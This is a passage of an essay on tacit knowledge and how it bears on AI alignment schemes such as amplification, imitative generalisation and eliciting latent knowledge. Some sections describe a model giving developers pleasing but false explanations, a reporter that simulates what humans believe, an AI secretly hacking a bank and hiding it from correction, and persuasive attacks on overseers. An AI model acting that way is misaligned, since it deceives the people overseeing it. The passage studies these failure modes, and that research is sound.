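- *Collective* knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there. Riding a bicycle through city traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what drivers in that city expect. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins compares people in a society to the neurons in one brain, and calls the individual a parasite on what the society knows.

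Only relational knowledge is merely unsaid. Collins's own fieldwork suggests that it can be very troublesome all the same.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth and later visited five laboratories in North America. The laser's parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

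Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working one. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed. Another group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working model, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

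The laboratories that gave the advice often didn't know which details mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously spent perhaps six months and £2,000 on electrodes that it found impossible to make. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. In another case, success depended on an electrical property of the transformer that everyone then thought insignificant.

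The study is weaker evidence of the limits of writing than it first appears, because the scientists were also withholding information. They saw each other as competitors, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anybody else to do it. A much fuller article appeared later, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but its readers at one American laboratory still began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right.

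Almost everything missing from the laser papers was relational tacit knowledge. Once somebody knew that the transformer mattered, they could say so in one sentence. Before that, neither side knew to ask about it.

Collins also gives an example of knowledge that never needs stating. A pupil can learn in a week to solve equations by moving terms from one side to the other. Nobody teaches the pupil that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, or on a cold day as on a warm one, and a list of all such rules would never end. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins says science is more about learning a language or culture than about transmitting separate bits of information. Hand-offs are shorter when the writer and reader share this background.

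### Checking a measurement without the skill

Some of the knowledge in Collins's second case proved much harder to put into words. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating. Physicists express this as a *quality factor*, which is higher the longer the ringing lasts. For about twenty years, a team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million, but before the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

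The hard part was hanging the crystal from a thread so that it lost hardly any energy. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Russian came back in 1999, and after another week they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present, having learned a skill that nobody had fully written down.

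The case casts some doubt on the hope that checking an expert's claim is easier than matching the expert's skill. Nearly every mistake in this experiment makes the crystal stop ringing too soon, so a laboratory that got a low value couldn't tell whether the Russians were wrong or its own thread was badly arranged. Physicists had to acquire most of the Russians' skill before they could test the claim.

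Yet the Glasgow team believed the Russian results within days, long before they saw a high reading. Their leader told Collins that the visitor would predict that a change would make things worse, and when they tried it, it did. They couldn't yet check his main claim, but they could check many small ones. This was good evidence but not conclusive, since being right about threads didn't guarantee that he was right about sapphire.

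### A program without its authors

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding in their own heads, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a *theory*, in Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do the work and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

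His main example concerns a *compiler*, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written one for a programming language, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. Group B received the full annotated code, documents discussing the design at length, and personal advice from group A.

Group B was highly motivated, but in several important cases it overlooked facilities that the compiler's structure already provided and the documents described. It proposed patches instead, which would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

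Other programmers later took over the compiler without help from group A. About ten years after that, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that the additions had made it ineffective.

In the INDEX problem, Alice could always satisfy Bob by sending him her whole string. Group A had more or less done the same for group B, which still got the wrong answers. Group B had read about the right facilities but didn't see that this was the time to use them. Naur thought a programmer with the theory sees that a new demand resembles something the program already handles. He doubted that anyone could write down criteria for such a resemblance, any more than for the likeness between two faces. The revived version of Ryle's regress depends on the same difficulty of knowing which rule applies.

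Naur concluded that newcomers should learn a program by working beside people who already understand it. He considered the program dead once the last of those people had left, and he thought a new team would often do better to solve the problem from scratch than to revive the code from its documents.

The anecdote is weak evidence for such a strong claim, because Naur heard it second-hand, it includes no measurements, and we can't tell whether group B was simply less able or more rushed. Programmers also take over strangers' code all the time, and much of it survives. But one detail of the story favours decomposition. Although group A's knowledge was hard to state in advance, whenever the group saw a proposal it could immediately say what was wrong, in terms group B understood. The nurse, who objects on hearing "the depot", may be in the same position.

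### What surgeons leave out

A few researchers have measured how much experts omit. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it and transcribed what they said. They then gave the same three a *cognitive task analysis*, a structured interview meant to draw out the steps and decisions that experts no longer notice. Three more surgeons had the same kind of interview, and the researchers drew up a reference list of 46 steps.

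| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number the teachers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 |
| Actions | 27 | 14 |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 |

The teachers left out about 28 of the 46 steps, and they explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. These omissions were unintentional, because with years of practice the steps of a procedure merge and the expert stops being aware of them separately.

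The experts described 44% of the steps when they simply recalled what they could at the start of the interviews, and 66% when prompted with questions. If three experts each missed a random third of the steps, all three would miss only about 4% of them, or two steps out of 46. Experts probably forget many of the same steps, so the real gain from asking several would be smaller.

Three surgeons is a very small sample, and the figures could be wrong in either direction. Because the researchers worked from transcripts, a step that a surgeon showed without describing would count as missing, though a student in the room would have seen it. But the reference list came from surgeons' own accounts, so it can't include anything that no surgeon can state.

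Interviewers can also use video to help experts remember what they know. For *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021), researchers showed clips of a heart bypass operation to nine specialists, including anaesthetists and the people who run the heart-lung machine. The interviews yielded 137 separate mental processes. Nobody knows how many the interviews missed, but few people would have guessed those 137 from the written steps of the operation.

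### A minute's instruction in chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within a day of hatching, long before the two look different. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and decides. Professionals can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports them saying that in many cases they have no idea how they do it.

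Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for the basis of the skill. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in 18 photographs. Looking only at those regions, they noticed that the bump was rounded outwards in males and flat or hollow in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the contrast, he agreed it was a good guide.

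They then gave the photographs to 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks, and told them that half the birds were male. Half of the participants spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shapes to look for. The rest read nothing. Everyone then judged the same photographs again in a different order. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years' experience, also took the test.

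| Group | Photographs judged correctly | Expected score if each type of chick were as common as in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who had read nothing fell from 59% to 54% on their second attempt, so practice doesn't explain the instructed novices' improvement. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 photographs, the correlation between their scores and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards. This suggests the sheet captured much of what the professionals were using, at least for photographs.

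The training did not make the novices into chick sexers. The photographs showed rare and difficult types, and the professionals had never worked from pictures. With a live bird, they can change the pressure of their fingers and watch how the bump moves. Biederman and Shiffrar think it very unlikely that their novices could have matched professionals at a hatchery, where handling the chick is also a skill.

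The last few percentage points of accuracy also matter a great deal. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. At 89.8%, a novice would have owed the hatchery about $2.67 for every hundred chicks. The professionals said they had needed two to six years to reach their best, and much of that time went on learning rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these types could have shortened the training considerably.

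Carlson had practiced the skill for half a century, but it took two outsiders, Biederman and Shiffrar, to state its main rule in a sentence. So what experts volunteer is a poor guide to how much an interviewer can learn from them. But Biederman and Shiffrar were also lucky in their subject, because a single contrast in shape settled most cases. They accept that other skills may have no such contrast, and that people would then have to compare each new case with remembered examples or weigh many cues together.

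### Which knowledge a question tree could do without

Relational knowledge mainly makes decomposition expensive. A district could pay someone to interview the nurse for three months, using maps and old decisions the way the surgeons' interviewers used prompts and film. The workers in the tree could then consult the results. The danger is that the interviews miss something and nobody notices, as with the transformer in the laser. Interviewing several experts, or doing a trial run with novices, would catch some of those gaps.

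Knowledge like group A's is mostly a problem for trees in which an expert writes a note and leaves. It would be less of a problem if the nurse saw every serious proposal and could object. But the tree would then depend on her, and so fall well short of replacing her or checking her work.

Somatic knowledge is seldom a problem for a question tree, because the other workers need only the result. A worker who wants to know how many of a hundred chicks are female can ask a sexer without learning the grip. Collective knowledge isn't a problem either if the workers come from the society they are reasoning about, because they already have it. Nobody has to explain to the Access worker why people avoid dark streets. An outsider might need to live in that society for years to learn such things, and that knowledge would go out of date as the society changed.

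The serious threat comes from judgement that rests on many weak cues rather than a simple contrast. An interviewer could record every visit the nurse remembers and still not capture how she weighs them. Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge don't settle whether she could put this weighing into words or just hasn't, and she can't tell by introspection, any more than Carlson could. To find out, somebody would have to draft a rule from her interviews, give it to novices, and compare their choices with hers on cases where the right answer is known. This is easy with chicks, because a sexer who is unsure can cut the bird open and look, but a district that opens a new clinic every few years has very few cases to test the rule on.

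## The tacit-knowledge objection to amplification, and its replies

The people who developed amplification met this problem early. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives an example he credits to Wei Dai. A translator has learned from many English phrases and their French versions. She can translate a new phrase, but she can't inspect the knowledge that lets her do it, only use it by translating. If a tree splits a sentence among workers who each see a few words, none of them can use a skill like hers.

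### Why the workers see so little

Christiano's reason for splitting up a sentence that anyone could read in a few seconds is safety. He worries about attacks, meaning messages that make a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Extra copies of the person don't help, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade the others. But if each worker sees only a very simple question, there may be no room in it for an attack.

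To define "simple", he imagines asking a person to pick a question at random. If µ(Q) is the chance of getting question Q, then the complexity of Q is:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

By this measure, the more common a question is, the simpler it is. "When did [a] happen?" is simpler than "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" because many other questions could lead someone to ask when [a] happened. Christiano estimates that if each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as it leaves out about 5 bits of information about the parent.

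He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Those figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so an ordinary 20-word sentence has around 100 bits, which puts it at the unsafe end.

Christiano therefore proposes to split the sentence anyway and accept a worse translation. After enough rounds, the system may have no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", which can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still carry out any kind of reasoning and recover lost skills by learning from books and human experts.

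In an earlier version of the scheme, each worker was a person with a whole day to think, who could translate the sentence directly. The translator is therefore a problem particularly for the secure version. Workers with more time or a longer context struggle only with skills that take longer to use or learn.

### The literal-minded helper

Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argued that the tree would lose much more than French. *Corrigibility*, as Dai used the word, roughly means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Amplification relies on people's sense of what this involves, because people decide how to split each task. Dai's argument goes like this:

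1. People who try to help somebody build up a picture of that person, interpret the request in the light of it, and balance what the person asked for against what the person would want. They can't say how they do most of this.
2. They can apply this knowledge only to whole requests in a familiar setting, much as the translator needs whole sentences.
3. A secure tree splits up everything, including the job of deciding how to split a task helpfully.
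4. The workers therefore can't use most of what they know about being helpful.

Dai expects this to produce an overly literal overseer. It would misread ambiguous requests without realising it, since someone with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence has two meanings. Learning from outside experts wouldn't obviously help. If the system shows an expert large pieces of a problem, it may corrupt the expert with an attack and then learn from the corrupted answers. If it shows only small pieces, the expert, like the workers, can't use tacit knowledge.

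Dai also asked why the tree needs people. Workers who can't use their own judgement are "human transistors", and a programmer could write their procedure as ordinary code. One answer was that such a program might be correct but too slow to use, and amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. People handling small questions can also do much more than hand-written rules.

### Splitting a sentence

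Christiano thought a straightforward split might work even for translation. Part of the tree would turn the text into a representation of its meaning, and another part would express that meaning in the other language. Dai asked how the tree would find the meaning of a 20-word sentence with a subtle ambiguity.

Christiano's workers consider every way of cutting the sentence in two. One cut separates "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" from the statement that they couldn't sit still for long. Some workers list plausible meanings for each half, and others judge which pairs of meanings make sense together. The workers then split each half in the same way. The sentence's 20 words can be cut down to single words in about 1.8 billion ways, but they contain only 210 distinct runs of consecutive words, so a tree that stored its answers could avoid most of the repetition.

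This simple version would miss the second meaning Dai had in mind. Christiano said the tree would have to go much deeper to find it, perhaps by searching a very large database for similar phrases. He based his optimism on a game in which somebody names a task that seems hard to split and he suggests a way to split it. He found it very hard to get stuck. But the game tests whether he can think of a next step, and a finished translation requires all the steps to work together.

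The workers in this tree are doing linguistics, and Dai pointed out that linguistics may be incomplete. If nobody had thought of implicature (what a speaker suggests without saying it), every worker would miss it. Machine translators learn from pairs of sentences without any explicit linguistics. A model trained by amplification might have to master linguistics to translate, even if linguistics is much harder to learn than translation. Christiano agreed that, in general, amplification can compete with ordinary training only if learning all the subtasks isn't much harder than learning the task itself.

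The tree is also hard to improve after a mistake. When a customer sends back a bad translation, a developer can use it to slightly adjust all of a neural network's weights. In a huge tree, it's unclear which workers should have answered differently. A programmer debugging translation software can notice that an intermediate result sounds wrong, but no worker in the tree sees enough of the sentence to do that.

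In reply, Christiano proposed adding the mistake to a store of past experience that later workers can consult. Another participant gave the example of a system that doesn't know vases can break. It breaks one, records that vases are breakable, and handles the next one carefully. The lesson from the vase fits in three words, but a bad translation often doesn't leave such a short lesson, and neither did most of the nurse's home visits.

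### Incompetent or dangerous

Suppose a user asks an AI to make money, and it secretly hacks a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Dai counted this as a failure of corrigibility. Christiano called it a failure of competence, and thought a capable system would probably avoid it. The AI would be incorrigible, in his sense, if it hid the hack *because* it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He cares most about preventing that sort of behaviour, and thinks an AI needs less understanding of people to avoid it than to be a good assistant.

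Dai later added a note to the essay saying he had used the word differently from Christiano. Christiano called the essay a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

Another participant wasn't reassured, and gave the example of an awkward friend who brings clever replies written on slips of paper to a date and reads them aloud. It's easy to tell him to leave the slips at home, but much harder to explain what was wrong with them in a way that would stop him from making a different mistake of the same kind. A well-meaning AI that lacks human tacit knowledge might likewise need correcting forever, and one of its mistakes could be catastrophic.

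Christiano replied that such examples show that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but not that an AI must share it to be safe. He thought that well-meant but catastrophic mistakes would be rare. If Christiano is right, a tree without the nurse's knowledge might build the clinic in the wrong place, but it would tell the district what it was doing and let people stop it.

### A bureaucracy that can't learn calculus

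Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related objection in March 2018. Christiano had described a system of people who each live for one day and pass messages to one another, though none of them understands the whole. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who follows rules for arranging Chinese symbols. The man's replies make sense to Chinese speakers, but he doesn't understand them.

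Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine agents who start the day knowing arithmetic and are clever enough to learn algebra by the end of it. He wanted to know how a group of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He chose it because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would teach it well enough for an engineer to use. His reasoning was roughly as follows:

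1. Inventing the method takes an understanding of calculus, and no agent lives long enough to acquire one.
2. If the group invents it anyway, the agents must be carrying out steps of a larger computation that they don't understand.
3. An agent's good intentions can guide only what the agent understands.
4. So the group's work could be harmful even if every agent in it means well.

Christiano agreed that combining well-meaning parts doesn't guarantee a well-meaning whole. But he thought a system goes wrong because of particular optimization pressures, and that designers can look for these. His plan was to start with weak agents that aren't optimizing for anything harmful, combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. He also thought that people who work only for short periods would eventually reach good enough answers. He saw the dispute as being about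 how far people can decompose thinking, and hoped to settle it by experiment.

Ought's relay began that September, but its players were already programmers, so it didn't test what happens when a task requires a concept that nobody has time to learn. Byrnes's linear algebra example raises the same difficulty for a language model.

An exact imitation of a person would avoid some of these problems, because it would have the person's tacit knowledge and good intentions. Yudkowsky liked this idea but thought it required too much. For example, it is harder to build a program whose games experts would mistake for those of Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, than to build one that beats him. Christiano agreed that exact imitation isn't plausible and said his approach doesn't depend on it.

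### Ramanujan's continued fraction

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano sets a demanding standard for how much HCH would have to understand. He calls a question-answering system *ascription universal* if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation, and he thinks the safety of amplification largely depends on whether HCH meets this standard. If a model has information its overseer lacks, the overseer may approve a plan without seeing what is wrong with it.

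One system *epistemically dominates* a second if nobody who had heard from both would have reason to trust the second over the first. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) applies this standard to the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan.

A friend once gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers on one side of house x add up to the same total as those on the other side. Ramanujan had to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. He replied with a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for streets of any length. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

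Checking an answer is easy. With 288 houses and x = 204, each side adds up to 20,706. A tree could find this solution without any insight, since the two sides match exactly when:

x² = n(n + 1)/2

It could give each of the 451 possible values of n to a different worker, or check the general solution step by step. The equation above is equivalent to (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1, so (2n + 1)/(2x) must be very close to √2, which has the continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting this off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, gives a solution, including 577/408 for the street with 288 houses. The steps are easy to follow, but they don't explain how Ramanujan knew to look for a continued fraction.

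Ramanujan left nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of the correct ones. According to the essay, explicit reasoning is good enough to check such results, but there is no reason to expect that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. One reply was that Ramanujan probably didn't think in a wholly different way from other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that can imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate him too.

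A different reply concerned how much computation HCH would need. Christiano assumed that HCH could epistemically dominate any computation if it had k times the computation's budget, for some fairly small k. The reader who raised the point guessed that HCH would first have to work out how a Ramanujan-like theorem prover operates. This might take vastly more effort than running the prover, and might even require a new theory of how to reason about unproved mathematics. Another reader suggested that HCH could reject whatever it can't understand within its budget. That would be safer, but HCH couldn't then use the Ramanujan-like prover.

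In mathematics, an overseer can often do without the intuition, because a proof settles whether a result is true. The nurse's intuition about a clinic comes with no proof, so an overseer would need to understand much more of her thinking before trusting it.

### What Alice is thinking

In 2020, Christiano gave the problem a more general form and called it *inaccessible information*, meaning things a model knows but that developers can't reliably train it to report. He described two ways for information to be accessible:

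- *Checking*: somebody can test it directly, using other accessible information. If a model predicts what Alice will say next, its developers can wait and listen.
- *Transfer*: the simplest model that supplies some accessible information also supplies this information. A model trained to predict the next day might work by simulating physics, for example, and the same simulation might predict the next month.

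Alice's thoughts seem to fail both tests. A model that predicts her words well probably represents her thoughts in some way, but it would need extra machinery to put them into language, and nobody could check the result.

Christiano was especially worried about knowledge that resembles intuition. Someone who senses that a piece of code will be hard to maintain may be able to say little more than that the feeling belongs to a large group of intuitions that they built up over a long time and that has a good track record. The nurse could say much the same about the depot.

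Developers could train the model to give answers about Alice that are plausible and consistent. But the model could do this in two ways. It could translate its representation of her thoughts into words, or it could work out and give whichever answer would most please the developers, a strategy Christiano calls the *instrumental policy*. The instrumental policy may well be simpler, because a model that understands people can already predict what will please them.

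A false explanation would sometimes score better than a true one. In an example from *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream because he refuses it every third day. It would be false but more convincing to explain that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and that today is cold.

One objection is that an honest model also has to think about its audience, since it must choose which truths are relevant and how to put them, so honesty and the instrumental policy may need similar amounts of computation. Another is that there may be no single fact about what Alice is really thinking for the model to report. This is less of a problem for the clinic, because whether patients will come has a definite answer, though it arrives too late.

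Christiano thought that ignoring inaccessible information would be harmful. He imagined a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. It would erode whatever it couldn't measure, including customer goodwill and code quality. People who use AI only for things they can check might similarly lose out to AIs that plan with everything they know. That danger requires only that some long-term goal be accessible, whereas helping people flourish requires that specific goal to be accessible.

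He also conceded that neither amplification nor *debate*, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, was very plausible as a complete and scalable solution. Sooner or later, the system would need knowledge that the tree never produces and that distillation therefore can't pass on. But he thought no other approach had made progress on this problem either, and he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy to work on.

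### Searching for notes that people can use

About a month later, Christiano suggested a way to get at some of this knowledge, which he called *learning the prior*. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Suppose all the huskies in the training photographs are standing on snow. A neural network might learn that a white lower half means "husky", and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. A person would find it far more plausible that "husky" means a wolfish, fluffy dog.

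The proposal is to search for a set of written notes, z, that people find plausible and that helps them give the right answers. People then decide what the notes imply for new cases. The best notes are those that maximise:

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P_H(z) is the probability a person H gives to the notes z before seeing any data. P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability H gives to the correct answer yᵢ in case xᵢ, taking the notes as true. If the cases are independent given the notes, then by Bayes' rule the search picks the notes H would find most probable after studying all the data.

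Suppose some linguists have 20 phrases in an unfamiliar language, all about animals, and know which ones refer to more than one animal. In those phrases, the noun always ends in *-ri*. They now want to read some phrases about tools. The table compares four possible sets of notes, using made-up probabilities and base-10 logarithms.

| Notes | Plausibility to H | Probability H gives each correct answer | Total score |
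|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | −6.0 |
| *-ri* means more than one | 1 in 100 | 0.95 | −2.4 |
| *-ri* means more than one animal, but only one tool | 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | −4.4 |
| A bare list of the 20 answers | About 1 in a million | 1 | −6.0 |

The list of answers does no better than having no notes, because its lower plausibility cancels its gain in accuracy. The two rules about *-ri* fit the animal phrases equally well, so a neural network has no basis in the data for choosing between them. But H, drawing on a sense of what languages are like, considers the simpler rule 100 times as likely.

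H could be wrong. In Kiowa, a Native American language, the same ending makes some nouns plural and others singular. In a comment on Barnes's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people are bad at judging how plausible even simple statements are before seeing evidence, and that this is the main reason they need science. Barnes replied that nobody has anything better than the best judgement of a person with AI help, and that science works mostly by collecting more data.

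The whole procedure has four steps:

1. People judge the plausibility of various notes and use them to answer individual cases. Developers train models to predict these judgements and answers.
2. With the help of those models, a computer searches for the notes with the highest score.
3. People use the winning notes to answer a random sample of the new cases.
4. Developers train another model to imitate these answers and use it for the remaining cases.

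H considers only one case at a time, so H never has to read all the data. The final model also works only on cases like the ones in its training sample, so it doesn't have to work out how a rule about animals applies to tools, which people have already done.

Ngo asked whether it would be enough to train a model to explain its predictions and to penalise explanations that sound fishy. According to Barnes, nothing would then force the explanations to match the model's actual reasoning. In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions from the notes, so convincing but useless notes get a low score.

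Biederman and Shiffrar did something like this by hand for their chick-sexing sheet, but they needed to find only one contrast in shape. A computer could search much longer notes and might find rules for skills that depend on hundreds of cues.

### When the notes are too long to read

Useful notes on a real language would have to include a dictionary, a grammar, thousands of idioms and a lot of information about how its speakers live. Christiano considers notes that run to trillions of words, and reading just one trillion at 250 words a minute would take about 7,600 years.

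He therefore proposes that a model produce any part of the notes on request, instead of anyone writing them out in full. Each part would refer to slightly simpler parts, and following these references would eventually lead to something a person could read. Amplification would help people use the notes. Someone translating a sentence could ask one assistant which rules apply to the verb and another whether the phrase is an idiom, and each assistant could consult others about the relevant entries. Two models could also debate what the notes imply, quoting short passages to a human judge. People would need similar help to judge whether such long notes were plausible.

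A reader asked what the notes add if the workers in a tree can already look through the original data. Barnes answered that the tree might need a branch as large as the whole dataset for every question that depended on a pattern in it. With a million sentence pairs, workers might have to reread all of them to work out what one verb ending means. The notes let them reuse what the search has already found.

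This is a real answer to Dai's translator example, because the knowledge comes from the sentence pairs and no worker has to begin with a feel for the language. But people can still use only what the notes convey. Christiano recognised this limit in the version with short notes, which would forecast worse than a person who had spent years practising on the data. Longer notes and amplification are supposed to close that gap, but nobody has shown that they can. If part of a translator's skill can't be put into notes of any length, the original objection still applies.

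Notes might not have to be in words. In his summary of Barnes's essay, Rohin Shah thought that text would probably be too cumbersome and that z might instead be a neural network, with tools to help people understand it. The tools might label one part of the network as an ear detector and another as a husky detector. But the labels could be wrong, and a snow detector labelled "husky" would do equally well on the training photographs. To catch the error, a person would have to notice that it responded to pictures with no ears or tail.

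The search for good notes may also be impractical. It could be much harder than training a network directly on the data, and Ngo saw no way to judge the plausibility of a great many claims that affect one another. Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on learning the prior* describes it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for alignment.

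### Getting a model to report what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, address the problem of honest reporting directly. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the prediction they like best. The diamond is safe in some of these futures, but in others somebody has stolen it and tampered with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

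To predict the picture correctly after the tampering, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training it to tell people.

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions using the AI's internal calculations. Developers train it on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. But two very different reporters would give the same answers in the easy cases:

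- A *direct translator* converts what the AI knows into human terms. If the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, the reporter finds the diamond's position and says whether it is inside the vault.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The human simulator is a version of the instrumental policy. It goes wrong only when people are fooled, which is when they need the reporter. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it copies them.

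ELK requires much less than a full account of the AI's skill. People know what it means for a diamond to be missing, and they don't need to understand how the thief got in. Similarly, if an experienced AI were choosing the clinic site, planners might not need to know everything it had learned about the district. If they thought to ask "Will people from the eastern estates come here after dark?", an honest answer might be enough.

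Some knowledge may be harder to translate into human concepts. In another example from *Introduction to inaccessible information*, Alice is coughing because of exotic nanobots, for which people have no concept. A reporter limited to human concepts might report only that she is ill. Planners could get a similarly incomplete answer if the AI had learned to judge sites by some pattern that has no name.

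Christiano and colleagues look for a method that would work even in the worst case. One researcher proposes a training method, and another tries to describe a situation in which the method would produce a human simulator. In December 2021, they hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a difficulty for contest proposals that try to detect a human simulator by checking whether developers can easily adapt the reporter to related tasks, such as predicting how unsure people would be. Any reporter has a more complicated version that does the same job but is very hard to adapt. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the AI's knowledge, even this more complicated simulator could be simpler than an honest translator, and training might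 still favour it. The risk is greatest when the AI represents the world very differently from humans, because honest translation then takes the most work.

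## How entangled is the knowledge in a trained network

An honest reporter needs knowledge that can be divided into pieces small enough to put into words. The argument against factored cognition assumes that most of an experienced learner's knowledge can't be divided this way. This assumption is hard to test on a nurse, because nobody chose what she learned or recorded it. Researchers who train a neural network can choose every lesson, then check what else the lesson changed and whether the network can state what it learned.

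### Lessons that share connections

A neural network doesn't keep each fact in a place of its own. Even a very small network shows the consequences. Suppose a single unit estimates how likely an animal is to fly by adding up weights for the features the animal has:

y = w · x

The list x has a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent, and w holds the weights. If the estimate for animal A is off by e, the standard learning rule adds ηe to the weight of every feature A has, where η sets the size of the step. The estimate for another animal, B, then changes by:

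ηe (x_A · x_B)

The product in brackets is the number of features that A and B share. If robins and sparrows have four features each and share three, a lesson about robins moves the estimate for sparrows three quarters as far as it moves the estimate for robins. This overlap lets the network generalise to sparrows without separate training, but it also causes forgetting. If penguins also share three features with robins, a lesson that penguins can't fly lowers the estimate that robins can fly.

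McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, showed both effects in a larger network designed by the psychologist David Rumelhart. The network receives a living thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and must produce the right completions, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". Information about every living thing passes through the same eight units. During 500 passes through the training examples, the network came to represent plants differently from animals, and later birds differently from fish. McClelland and colleagues then taught it only that a sparrow is a bird. It correctly gave the sparrow the properties that robins and canaries have in common.

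Next they taught the network that penguins are birds that swim and can't fly. When trained on the penguin facts alone, the network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. Mixing the penguin facts in with the old examples made learning much slower but did almost no damage to what the network already knew.

The damage can be far worse when the facts are arbitrary. In one experiment, people learned a list of word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then a second list that paired the same first words with new partners, such as "locomotive–banana". After learning the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. A network given the same kind of task lost almost all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. Researchers can reduce this *catastrophic interference* by making the patterns overlap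 less, but then the network also generalizes less from one thing to another.

The premise that knowledge is entangled is partly right. Nobody can easily cut the penguin lesson out of Rumelhart's network, because the weights that hold it also hold what the network has learned about robins. But a hand-off doesn't require this. Someone who wants to know what robins can do can query the network and get a clear answer, even though that knowledge is spread over weights also used for every other animal.

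### A fast store and a slow one

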